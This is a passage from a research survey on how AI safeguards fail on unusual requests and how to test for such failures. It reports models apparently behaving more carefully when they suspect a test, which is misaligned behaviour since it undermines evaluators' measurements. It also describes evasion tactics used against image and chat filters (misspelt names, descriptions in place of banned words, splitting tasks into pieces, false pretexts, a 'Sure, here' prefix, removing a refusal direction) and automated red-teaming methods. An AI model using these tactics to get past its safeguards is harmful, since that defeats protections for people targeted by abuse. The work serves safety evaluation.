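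If, for example, 12 of the 12,000 techniques worked, the attack success rate during the search would be 0.1 percent. That rate would be a poor predictor of success in the later operation, which used only techniques that had already succeeded. The laboratory sought reasoning, not weapons instructions, but an adversary could search for gaps in other safeguards in the same way.

Individuals can share the work of finding jailbreak prompts. From early 2023 until 2024, a website called JailbreakChat collected prompts that people could combine with any harmful request. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes how users voted for the prompts that worked and the site listed those with the most net votes first. A newcomer could therefore start with the top-ranked prompt without testing any.

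*Do Anything Now* (2023) found that jailbreak prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or the chat service Discord, and reached dedicated websites an average of 23 days later. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts publicly, to avoid detection. One family of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to these websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Public collections therefore probably miss some of the prompts in use. They also can't show what people did with the answers.

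*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) sorted the shared prompts into patterns such as playing a character, shifting attention to another task, and claiming special privileges. These patterns often give the model a competing aim as well as putting the request in an unusual form, so their popularity is weak evidence that people exploit atypical wording itself.

### Avoiding blocked names in image generators

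In October 2023, users of the forum 4chan were making antisemitic pictures with Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, which ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Journalists tested the service's filters for Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023). The filters consistently blocked prompts containing the word "Nazi" but often allowed the names of particular Nazi military units. They also blocked the names of Auschwitz and Dachau but often allowed the name of a lesser-known concentration camp.

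The filters caught the best-known members of a category and missed rarer ones. Bellingcat concluded that the service probably checked prompts against a list of keywords, which would be a simpler cause than a skewed average or a learned shortcut. Descriptions also got past the filters. One prompt described a militant, a kneeling prisoner and a flag without naming any group, and the service produced a scene like an Islamic State execution.

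The journalists ran these tests themselves, but forum posts showed that users were looking for similar gaps. One 4chan user warned others that the service was sensitive to a certain word and suggested describing the object instead. In the first days of October, 254 posts on the site's politics board included the tool's address. That number indicates interest in the tool, not how many people needed a workaround. Many may not have needed one, because the filters were loose.

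A few months later, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread from 4chan to Telegram and then to X. 4chan users had competed daily for weeks to find words that would get past image filters, according to *Taylor Swift deepfakes originated from AI challenge, report says* (2024), a Bloomberg story in The Star about research by the network-analysis company Graphika. One picture stayed on X for 17 hours and had more than 45 million views.

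Neowin's *Microsoft patched the Designer AI loophole* reports that users misspelled celebrities' names in their prompts, or described sexual acts without using the usual terms. In a test by 404 Media, Designer refused an actress's name but accepted it with an extra word in the middle. Microsoft then strengthened the tool's protections.

This is strong evidence that people exploit unusual wording and that harm can follow, but it is less clear that the harm depended on the wording. Celebrity deepfakes had circulated for years, and the same people might have used an unfiltered tool if they had been unable to get around these filters.

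In a third case, Microsoft sued a network that had allegedly used stolen customer credentials to make thousands of abusive images, many of them sexual pictures of celebrities. According to Microsoft's May 2025 account, members reworked blocked prompts and shared the ones that succeeded. When filters rejected a celebrity's name, members sometimes described the person's appearance instead, and when filters rejected other words, they replaced letters with symbols such as subscripts. The account does not show how many of the images came from such prompts.

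People reworded text to avoid filters before these tools existed. On moderated social platforms, users have long written "unalive" for "kill" or "suicide", often to discuss the subject without having their posts removed. Once a substitute becomes common, moderators can add it to their filters, which gives users a reason to invent another.

### Pretexts and harmless-looking pieces

Reports on language models describe a different pattern. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) draws on more than 40 networks the company had disrupted since February 2024. In the cyber operations it covers, OpenAI's models consistently refused openly malicious requests, and the operators generally made requests that looked innocuous. For example, one Russian-speaking developer requested separate pieces of code and probably assembled them into malware elsewhere. OpenAI found no evidence that its models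 had given these groups new offensive capabilities.

Anthropic found a similar pattern among the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building surveillance software, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user spread the work over smaller sessions. A group in Yemen also split up its work and hid its purpose while using Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group tested a guided rocket, apparently without success.

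When an adversary splits a harmful task into pieces, each piece is often not an atypical instance of a harmful concept, because it may not be harmful on its own. Code that reads the passwords saved in a browser could belong to spyware or to a legitimate password manager. Training a model to refuse such requests would make it refuse honest programmers too. The harm is visible only in the whole project, which may span many sessions and accounts.

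Other cases in Anthropic's report are closer to rewording. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to score a radio station's staff partly on their politics. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the operator gave it a neutral label and kept the scoring. In another case, Claude helped edit research documents that emphasised the functions modified chikungunya viruses had lost over those they had gained. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm, so this case may be borderline.

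False pretexts are common too. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed attackers who asked Gemini to act as a security expert and presented their search for router weaknesses as an audit. In an earlier report, from November 2025, the group described others who posed as students. A pretext can leave the technical request in plain words and change only its apparent purpose, so training on more styles and dialects would not obviously help.

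All of this evidence comes from companies investigating their own products, and they can report only what they detect. If odd wording got a request past both the model and the company's monitoring, the reports would not include it. Anthropic also warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" because it chose the most notable and novel ones. The reports therefore show that adversaries use these methods, but not how common each one is.

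### When plain requests are enough

Much misuse may need no unusual wording. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that attackers most often use language models as other people do, for research and troubleshooting. The two Chinese influence operations in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) mostly asked ChatGPT for short comments and cartoons about American policy. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident but produced much of what else they asked for. Most of the resulting posts attracted little or no engagement.

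Plain requests did far more damage when a safeguard was weak. In late December 2025, users of X began openly asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok had created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. According to SpaceDaily, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, put the total at about three million images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

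The larger figure is extrapolated from a sample classified with the help of an AI tool. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the figure includes images of people in swimwear and does not separate altered photographs of real people from wholly invented pictures. But even a much smaller total would far exceed the thousands of images in Microsoft's lawsuit.

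*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok usually refused to produce nude images but complied with requests for revealing clothes. Those requests were common and plainly worded, so the problem was probably which requests its developer, xAI, had decided to block, rather than a failure to recognise an unusual form. Workarounds become more useful once a company blocks the plain request. CIR's *Grok'd* reports that on 9 January 2026, days after X had promised to act against illegal content, analysts found two workarounds in 15 minutes. Their test does not show whether other users did the same.

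An adversary can also take a refused request to another model. The chikungunya researchers reached Claude through an unauthorised platform. Its developer had built in a fallback that sent a competitor's model the prompts Claude would refuse. Before releasing one version, the developer ran a test that failed if such prompts still reached Claude. For someone with this option, finding an unusual wording is worthwhile only if the stricter model is sufficiently better than the more permissive one.

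Nobody has good figures for comparing these routes. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that harms from AI-generated content, such as scams and non-consensual intimate images, are well documented, but that systematic data on their prevalence and severity are limited. Anthropic notes that the field has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, so even a full count of successful jailbreaks would not measure the harm they caused.

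### Reaching a gap by accident

Many people who try to get past a chatbot's safeguards have no harmful plan. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) found 228 survey respondents who had tried. Common reasons were exploring the limits, entertainment, and wanting information the chatbot had refused to give. Some of them may still receive dangerous information or find a wording that others later misuse.

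Other people reach atypical cases without trying, because their usual way of writing differs from the calibration examples. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini gave unsafe answers more often in Chinese than in English, so someone who normally writes in Chinese would face the higher rate. Slang, dialect or an unusual script could also make an unsafe answer more likely when a person in distress asks about methods of self-harm.

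Even rare accidents can produce many unsafe answers. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. If one in 10,000 of them sent one harmful request a week in an unusual form, and 5 percent of those requests got unsafe answers, there would be 3,500 such answers a week. Reports on malicious groups would not include these accidental cases.

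The average over all users can also hide how unevenly this risk falls. If 1 percent of requests are in a language where safeguards often fail, that language has little effect on the overall attack success rate. But someone who writes only in that language encounters the safeguards' higher failure rate with every harmful request, as does an adversary who chose the language on purpose.

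## How can a test set be built to include atypical instances?

Testers can divide a harmful concept into groups, including unusual ones, and draw a fixed number of test cases from each. They can report a failure rate for each group as well as an overall average. Choosing and filling the groups is hard because nobody has a full list of a concept's atypical instances. An unusual test case may also turn out to be harmless or beyond the model's abilities.

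### Why a random sample misleads

Suppose 2 percent of the harmful requests a model receives are atypical. The model gives unsafe answers to 60 percent of these and to 1 percent of the rest. Its average failure rate is

0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0218

or about 2.2 percent, which looks fairly safe.

A random sample of 1,000 harmful requests would contain about 20 atypical ones. About 12 of those and 10 of the others would get unsafe answers. A tester who only counts the 22 failures has no reason to suspect that more than half come from 2 percent of the requests. Even a tester who sorts the requests into groups would learn little about the atypical ones. With 12 failures in 20, a 95 percent confidence interval for their failure rate runs from about 39 to 78 percent. If the atypical requests fall into ten equally rare kinds, each kind has a 14 percent chance of being absent from the sample.

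The average can also make a partial repair look thorough. If the developer reduces the failure rate on typical requests from 1 to 0.1 percent, the average drops to 1.3 percent, but the model still fails on 60 percent of atypical requests.

### Sampling each group separately

In stratified sampling, the tester divides the population into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and takes a random sample from each. We would expect 300 failures among 500 atypical requests and 5 among 500 typical ones. The standard error of the atypical failure rate, a measure of its likely sampling error, is then 2.2 percentage points instead of 11.

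The raw failure rate in this test is 305 in 1,000, or 30.5 percent, because atypical requests make up half of the test set. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, the tester weights each group's rate by the group's share of the population, as in the earlier formula for the average attack success rate. Equivalently, the tester can multiply each group's failures by the number of requests that each test case represents. If the population contains 2,000 atypical and 98,000 typical requests, each atypical test case represents 4 requests and each typical one represents 196. The estimate is 300 × 4 + 5 × 196 = 2,180 failures in 100,000 requests, or 2.2 percent again. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) applies the same weighting when fitting a safety detector to a sample in which unsafe examples are under-represented by a factor of 50.

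In this example, improving the estimate for atypical requests doesn't make the overall estimate less precise. The overall rate has a standard error of 0.44 points, compared with 0.46 for the random sample. A tester who doesn't know where the failures are can adjust the sample sizes during testing. One method in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives more tests to strata whose failure rates look high or are still uncertain, then weights the results as above.

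The weights need to describe a stated population. Weights estimated from requests that a filter flagged as harmful may be too low for atypical requests, because the filter may have missed many of them. The right population also depends on the question. For an adversary who uses atypical requests half the time, the failure rate is 30.5 percent rather than 2.2 percent. Publishing the failure rate for each group, which does not depend on the weights, lets readers apply their own weights.

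The judge that labels answers as safe or unsafe may also be less accurate for some groups than for others. Suppose a judge recognises 95 percent of unsafe answers in plain English but only 60 percent of those in archaic prose. If the model fails on 60 percent of archaic requests, the measured failure rate will be about 36 percent. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore proposes estimating the judge's error rates separately for each group. Zhou and colleagues similarly compared their judge with a human. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.92 for English answers, 0.82 for Chinese ones and 0.81 for answers to prompts that mixed the two languages.

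### Hidden subgroups in medical images

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) found that averages can hide serious failures. One model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays had an overall AUROC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewed its errors and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in images without a chest tube, the usual treatment. The researchers then labelled the test images for tubes and found an AUROC of 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a tube and 0.77 for those without.

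About 80 percent of the collapsed lungs in the test set had been treated with a chest tube, so these easier cases dominated the average score. The model did worst on untreated patients, whose condition can be fatal. Untreated cases were atypical only in the data, and a doctor might not think to list them as unusual because they would probably seem typical.

### Writing atypical cases by hand or by rule

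One way to find atypical cases is to list the concept's subclasses, as Saha and colleagues did when they combined 79 objects with sizes, colours and materials. Readers can see exactly what the list covers, and testers can check whether suppression weakens with distance from the erased concept. This method suits rare kinds of a concept that has an agreed hierarchy, such as vehicles, rather than one that lacks it, such as harassment.

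Another way is to describe the concept in words further and further from its name. For most concepts in *EMMA*, Wei and colleagues used ten synonyms, five short descriptions and five long ones. This tests unusual wordings of a concept rather than rare kinds of it, and the scores show how quickly suppression weakens as the wording moves away from the name. However, ChatGPT wrote all the descriptions, so those for a given concept may be more alike than if different people had written them.

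Testers can also start from a fixed set of harmful requests and rewrite each one in other styles or languages. Galisai and colleagues did this for the humanities benchmark, keeping each request's goal and hazard label. Each rewrite can be compared with its original, so differences in harmfulness or difficulty between requests largely cancel out. The comparison isolates style only if the rewrite changes nothing else, but these rewrites also added a second task.

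A language model that rewrites harmful requests may refuse or soften them. To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues produced three of their four rewordings with translation software and a rule-based program that mixes languages. On average, testing with one of their five wordings found about 53 percent of the requests that got an unsafe answer in at least one wording, and testing with three found about 85 percent. But three of the rewordings relied on the same Chinese translation software, and the percentages describe only this set, so they cannot show how many wordings would be enough in general.

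### Searching for varied failures

Software can also search for prompts that a model fails on. A simple search that rewards only success tends to return many versions of one effective prompt. Quality-diversity search looks for the best prompt of each kind instead. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, were the first to use it to find harmful prompts for language models. Their method works as follows:

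1. The tester sets up a grid with ten risk categories, such as self-harm, on one side and ten styles, such as slang or role play, on the other. Each of the 100 cells stores one prompt.
2. The program picks a stored prompt at random and chooses a target cell for a new one, favouring cells whose current prompts work poorly.
3. A language model rewrites the stored prompt to fit the target cell's risk category and then its style. The program discards the result if it is too similar to the prompt it came from.
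4. The model under test answers the new prompt. A judge model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the target cell, and decides which is more unsafe.
5. If the new prompt wins, it replaces the old one. The program then picks another stored prompt and repeats the process.

A prompt that works for one crime may need only small changes to work for another, so the rewriting can extend one successful prompt to other parts of the grid.

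After 2,000 rounds, about 92 percent of the stored prompts drew unsafe answers from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98 percent did from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The program keeps only the best prompt it finds for each cell, so these percentages show that failures exist in nearly every cell, but they don't measure how often ordinary requests fail. Each of the 100 cells gets 20 candidates on average, so even a low chance of success per candidate can fill much of the grid with successful prompts.

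A full grid does not guarantee varied prompts either. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the similarity check, the success rate rose from 92 to 99 percent, but the search reused effective wording across cells. Overlap between prompts, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

### From stored prompts to trained attackers

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, used a larger grid of 14 risk categories and 11 styles, with plain requests as one of the styles. Instead of only rewriting stored prompts, they trained four small language models to write new ones, each specialising in some of the styles. For a prompt that is meant to fit a given cell, the reward is the average, over the tested model's answers, of

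P(intended risk category) × P(intended style) × P(unsafe answer)

Judge models estimate the three probabilities. A prompt that is 90 percent likely to get an unsafe answer in the right risk category but only 10 percent likely to be in the intended style scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The attackers therefore gain little by repeating one successful style everywhere.

The table shows the share of the 154 cells that each source of prompts filled, for three models under test.

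| Source of prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing safety data sets | 11% | 12% | 13% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96% | 98% | 98% |

By this measure, the existing data sets, including AdvBench, were very narrow. Rainbow Teaming's coverage seems surprisingly low for a method designed to fill a grid. Its program assigns each rewritten prompt to the target cell, whereas Wang and colleagues had judge models classify the finished prompts, and many of them probably ended up in a different cell.

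Coverage counts a cell as filled whether or not its prompt succeeds. Wang and colleagues also added up the judge's probabilities of an unsafe answer over all cells. Dividing their totals by 154 gives averages of 0.66 for Llama, 0.61 for Gemma and 0.85 for Qwen, all lower than the share of cells filled. When they had a different model classify the styles, the totals fell by 2 to 10 percent but stayed above those of the two other attacker-training methods they rechecked. They note that a different set of categories could also change the scores.

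### Grouping prompts without a grid

A search can also form its own groups of prompts. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) tests a method that sorts similar prompts into groups called species and uses them to choose which prompts to rewrite next. It compares two measures of similarity, one based on embeddings and one on whether two prompts logically imply each other. Each run started from the same 50 prompts and tested 2,000.

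The variety of prompts depended heavily on the choice of measure. One version of the search, which used embeddings, had 21 species with prompts in the highest score band, and these covered 20 topics. The matching version, which used implication, had 70 ungrouped prompts in that band, but they covered only seven topics, and almost half of them traced back to a single starting prompt about attacking databases. The 50 best prompts had a median score of 0.80 in both versions, so a tester looking only at scores would not have noticed the difference in variety.

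Both versions grouped prompts into species by linking close neighbours, so if prompt A is close to B and B is close to C, all three join one species, even if A and C are unrelated. In a preliminary analysis, 81 percent of the grouped prompts were off topic for their species when closeness was measured by implication, compared with 1.7 percent when it was measured by embeddings.

Shelar and Desell also tried a rule that groups prompts by their distance to each species' best prompt, but the score differences between the two rules were too uncertain to rank them. The best prompts became less varied over time in every version, so the number of species alone is a poor measure of coverage. Shelar and Desell recommend reporting topics, variety and scores together. Their results cannot be compared with the percentages for fixed grids, because a search that makes its own groups has no set number of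 cells to fill.

Any search also produces prompts tailored to the model it ran on. Samvelyan and colleagues found that prompts developed on Mistral 7B succeeded 96 percent of the time on that model but only 1 percent on Llama 2-chat 7B. A comparison of the two models using those prompts would be biased against Mistral. It would be fairer to run a new search on each model with the same number of attempts.

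### Checking that each case is a fair test

A rewritten request may no longer belong to the harmful concept. *HarmTransform* (2025) reports that some requests become so indirect that even people cannot tell them from harmless text, and recommends excluding them. It uses a language model to compare each rewrite with its original and reports the share that keep the harmful intent. If a fifth of the rewrites in a test set are harmless and all get safe answers, a model that fails on half of the rest will appear to fail on only 40 percent of the test set.

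The check can introduce errors. A judge that sees the original may read its harmful purpose into a vague rewrite. A judge that sees only the rewrite may miss the harm because the wording is unusual, and so throw out the most useful test cases. Human readers should therefore check at least a sample, and some of these readers should see the rewrites without the originals.

The model must also be able to produce the concept from the prompt. Wei and colleagues left out celebrities that the unedited image model could not draw reliably, but the model still failed on more than 90 percent of descriptions of the celebrities they kept. Testers therefore need to try the unedited model on every form of prompt, not just on names. For refusal training, they can send harmless requests in the same unusual form as the harmful ones. If the model can't follow a cake recipe in a home-made cipher, its failure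 to answer a harmful request in that cipher is weak evidence of safety. Such cases are worth keeping for later models, which may understand them.

The person or model scoring the results also has to recognise the concept in its unusual forms. Saha and colleagues checked their images with four vision models. For each erasure method, the four models' estimates of how often the erased concept appeared were within three percentage points of one another. This agreement makes it less likely that errors peculiar to one model explain the result, though all four could still miss the same unusual forms.

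### Kinds that nobody listed

A test set can fill every cell of its grid and still omit whole kinds of request. The 11 styles that Wang and colleagues used include slang, misspellings and uncommon dialects, but not verse or foreign languages, so their 98 percent coverage figure does not measure coverage of either.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues encountered the same limit in medicine. A list of subgroups written in advance depends on what its author knows, and new treatments can make it outdated. Reviewing a model's errors can reveal unlisted subgroups, as it did with chest tubes, but reviewers may overlook a subgroup with only a few cases. Automatic clustering of the model's internal features helped with the chest X-rays, where 17 percent of the images in a high-error cluster had tubes, compared with 84 percent in a low-error one. Clustering did not separate the known subgroups in a collection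 of bone and joint X-rays.

Later work still describes the problem as unsolved. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that failures do not always correlate with the patient and scan information developers have. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that training encourages a network to ignore differences irrelevant to its task, which is a problem for clustering. Differences in how a scanner produced an image might then cause errors without forming a visible cluster.

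Testers of language models can likewise read through failures and add a new group when they see a pattern. They should then measure that group's failure rate on new cases, because the original ones were chosen because they failed. People outside the team could also contribute kinds of instances that the team did not think of.

### When a test set becomes training data

Developers can train on a test set, deliberately or because it appears in text they collect from the web, and later test results can then be misleading. Samvelyan and colleagues ran their search 15 times on Llama 2-chat 7B, trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the runs, and tested it on the 300 prompts from the other three. The success rate of those prompts fell from 92 percent to 0.3 percent. But when they ran a new search on the retrained model, 39 percent of the resulting prompts succeeded.

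The training did make the model safer, since a new search had reached 92 percent before training. But the unseen prompts came from the same grid and the same rewriting model as the training prompts, so they tested little beyond what the model had just learned. Keeping part of a test set private would protect against direct memorisation, but not against this similarity between test and training prompts. Testers also need new searches and some forms of request that the developer has never seen.

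Models may also recognise a test without having trained on it. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. Atypical cases could be especially easy to recognise as tests, because few ordinary users hide a request for weapon instructions in a theological dispute. If a model behaves more carefully when it suspects a test, its measured failure rate on such cases will be too low.

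### A proposal to sample by typicality

None of the experiments described so far selected its test cases by a typicality score. Saha and colleagues came closest, sorting their results by how similar each prompt's embedding was to that of the erased concept. The following design is therefore a proposal.

A tester would collect a large pool of requests that people agree are harmful, say 10,000 from many sources, and a pool of harmless ones. The tester would compute the typicality ratio for each harmful request, using the harmful pool as members and the harmless pool as non-members. The tester would then rank the harmful requests by this ratio, split them into five equal bands, and test 200 from each. If failures became steadily more common towards the least typical band, that would be more direct evidence of a link between failure and typicality than most existing experiments provide.

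The tester would have to choose a similarity measure before seeing any failures, and the measure should not come from the safeguard under test. If a harmfulness probe supplied the scores, the least typical requests would largely be those the probe misses, so the finding that atypical requests evade the probe would be true almost by definition. Since human and model measures of typicality often differ, it would be worth running the test once with human ratings and once with the model's embeddings.

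Rare topics could also distort the results, since a model may fail to give a harmful answer only because it lacks the knowledge. Comparing different wordings of the same request would reduce this problem. The design would still miss any kind of request absent from the pool, so it could supplement a search for new kinds but not replace it.

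## How can the probability of rare failures be estimated?

Testers can estimate a rare failure rate without millions of tests. They can sample more heavily where failures are more common and correct for the oversampling, or extrapolate from the riskiest cases in a small test. The estimate applies only to a particular set or distribution of prompts, so it gives no information about kinds of request missing from that set or distribution.

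If D(x) is the probability that a user sends prompt x, and p(x) is the probability that the model's answer to it is unsafe, then

overall failure rate = Σ_x D(x) p(x)

A failure is in the input tail when D(x) is small and in the output tail when p(x) is small. Most of the methods below address only one tail.

### What zero failures show

Suppose a model passes n independent tests. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5 percent. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the formula for small medical trials in which no patient is harmed:

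upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model passes all 300 tests, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1 percent. With only 20 tests, the bound is about 14 percent. A perfect result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench gives a bound of 0.57 percent, so the model could still give as many as 5,700 unsafe answers per million harmful requests.

A perfect result is therefore good evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures this by comparing a possible failure rate with one half as large. If the rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, 520 passes without a failure reduce the odds of the higher rate relative to the lower by a factor of about 14. If they are 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, the same result reduces those odds by only 23 percent.

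The bound also depends on what the tester sampled. Testing 300 different prompts once each bounds the average failure rate over prompts of that sort, while sampling 300 answers to one prompt bounds the failure rate for that prompt alone. If the 300 prompts are 20 rewordings each of 15 requests, and all rewordings of a request get the same result, the tester effectively has 15 tests and a bound of 18 percent.

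### The cost of plain sampling

To estimate a rate rather than limit it, a tester needs to see some failures. The relative standard error, which is the likely sampling error as a share of the rate itself, is

√((1 − p) / (n p))

Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with a relative standard error of 10 percent takes about a million sampled answers, of which about 100 would be failures. A tester who needs such an estimate for each of several hundred prompts would have to generate and judge hundreds of millions of answers.

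### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces this cost by drawing answers from a second model that gives unsafe ones more often. For k answers x₁ to x_k to the same prompt, the estimate is

estimated p = (1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) × P_target(xᵢ) / P_sampling(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. An answer's weight is its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the sampling model, so an answer that the sampling model gives 1,000 times as often as the target model has a weight of 1/1,000. This is the same idea as reweighting the groups in a stratified test set.

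Suppose the target model can give two unsafe answers to a prompt, A with probability 0.00006 and B with probability 0.00004, so the true rate is 1 in 10,000. The sampling model gives A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.1. The weights are 0.00006 / 0.3 = 0.0002 for A and 0.00004 / 0.1 = 0.0004 for B. If ten draws contain three As, one B and six refusals, the estimate is (3 × 0.0002 + 1 × 0.0004) / 10 = 0.0001, which equals the true rate. Ten draws will usually give a less accurate estimate, but with 500 draws the relative standard error is 6 percent. Plain sampling would need about 2.8 million answers to reach the same relative standard error.

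The method works badly if the sampling model gives some unsafe answers much less often than the target does. Suppose the target also gives a third unsafe answer, C, with probability 0.0001, but the sampling model gives it with probability 0.00001. The true rate of unsafe answers is now 2 in 10,000. A run of 500 draws has a 99.5 percent chance of missing C, and a run that misses it gives an estimate of about half the true rate. If a run includes C, C's weight of 10 makes the estimate about 100 times too high. Although the estimates are right on average over many runs, the estimate from an individual run will almost always be too low.

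### Estimating rare answers to one prompt

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to estimate the probability of unsafe answers. They first showed that checking a single answer to each request can miss unsafe behavior. They gave five safety-trained models 313 plainly worded harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and had a judge model score 10,000 answers to each request. The table shows the share of requests that got an unsafe answer.

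| Model | One answer, always taking the likeliest word | At least one of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is sensitive to the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, it will flag at least one answer for 63 percent of the requests even if the model never fails. The low figures for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest that the judge was more accurate than that on their answers, but some of the rarest failures it flagged may still be its own mistakes.

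Angell and colleagues made a sampling model by steering the target model, partly removing its refusal direction. Strong steering produces more unsafe answers, but they are less like the target's own answers, which makes the weights uneven and the estimate noisy. They therefore blended the steered model's word probabilities with the target's, then switched to the target alone after a certain number of words. They chose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point through a search on a tenth of the requests.

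The resulting estimates generally agreed with those from plain sampling of 10,000 answers, but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. The comparison with plain sampling is convincing for rates of 1 in 100, where plain sampling finds about 100 failures, but much less so for 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 10,000 answers contain one failure on average and none 37 percent of the time, and the comparison left out requests for which plain sampling found no failures.

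The refusal direction is a difference in means, computed from 128 harmful requests in standard benchmarks and 128 ordinary instructions, so removing it may make typical unsafe answers common but leave unusual ones, like C in the example, as rare as before. Blending in the target model ensures that the sampling model can give every answer the target can, but not that it will do so within 500 draws. The method also needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models.

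Angell and colleagues used a method that required little compute per prompt to estimate how wording affects the probability of rare outputs. They had the model Grok-3 write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of an unsafe answer was about 1 in a million in the original wording and 19 percent in the worst rewording. Plain sampling confirmed the general pattern. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 100 requests 100 times, it gave at least one unsafe answer to 11 percent of the requests in their original wording and 61 percent in the wording with the highest estimate. A precise estimate for one prompt can therefore differ greatly from the probability for the same request in other words.

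*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) presents a method for predicting a lower bound on how many answers a model will give to a new prompt before the first unsafe one, at a chosen level of confidence such as 90 percent. A developer could apply stricter checks to prompts with a low bound.

### Finding varied unsafe answers

Sometimes a tester wants examples of unsafe answers more than an estimate of how often they occur. Sampling many answers to the same prompt raises the chance of finding an unsafe one, but most will be nearly identical refusals. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, reduce this waste by dropping repetitive answers before the model finishes them.

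The method starts 1,024 answers to get 64, stopping each after 64 tokens. It keeps the 256 that best combine likely wording with differences in meaning, extends those by another 64 tokens, then keeps the best 64 and finishes them. For answers of 512 tokens, it generates about 106,000 tokens instead of the 524,000 needed to write all 1,024 in full. The measured running time was 8 to 29 percent of the time for the full set, with the largest savings on long answers.

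Across four models and four benchmarks, the method found at least one unsafe answer for an average of 96 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 70 percent for 64 ordinary samples. For every combination of model and benchmark, its success rate was at least 97 percent of the rate achieved with 1,024 full answers. But it does not estimate the probability of an unsafe answer, because it favours unusual answers and does not use weights to correct for that. Hajra and colleagues also found more failures when they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, so a tester who wants the rate in ordinary use must keep the settings that users will have.

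The unsafe answers can then serve as training data. Hajra and colleagues trained a model to prefer refusals over the unsafe answers that each sampling method had found. Before this training, 75 percent of test prompts got at least one unsafe answer in 64 tries. Training reduced this to 24 percent with answers from the new method, 36 percent with answers from ordinary sampling and 41 percent with answers from diverse beam search, an older way of generating varied text.

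Hajra and colleagues attribute the gain to the greater variety of the training answers. But their method also found unsafe answers to more prompts, so quantity may explain part of the gain. An experiment with equal numbers of unsafe answers to the same prompts would separate the two effects. The comparison measures only attack success, so it does not show whether the training also increased over-refusal.

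Some unsafe answers are too rare for any of these methods to find. With Qwen3-32B on AdvBench, sampling 1,024 full answers per prompt found an unsafe one for only 56 percent of prompts, and the new method found one for 43 percent. Adding the words "Sure, here" to each prompt made unsafe answers common enough for the new method to find one for 100 percent of prompts.

### Estimating rare prompts

Estimating the input tail requires a probability for every prompt, which nobody has for real users. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) defines an artificial distribution instead. Its framework, RARETRAP, draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve and uses them to pick 40 points in the embedding space of a small "surrogate" model. The token nearest to each point goes into the prompt. RARETRAP sends this prompt to the model under test and scores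 the severity of the answer. It needs only the text of the answer, so it works on commercial models.

To reach rare failures, RARETRAP climbs towards them in stages:

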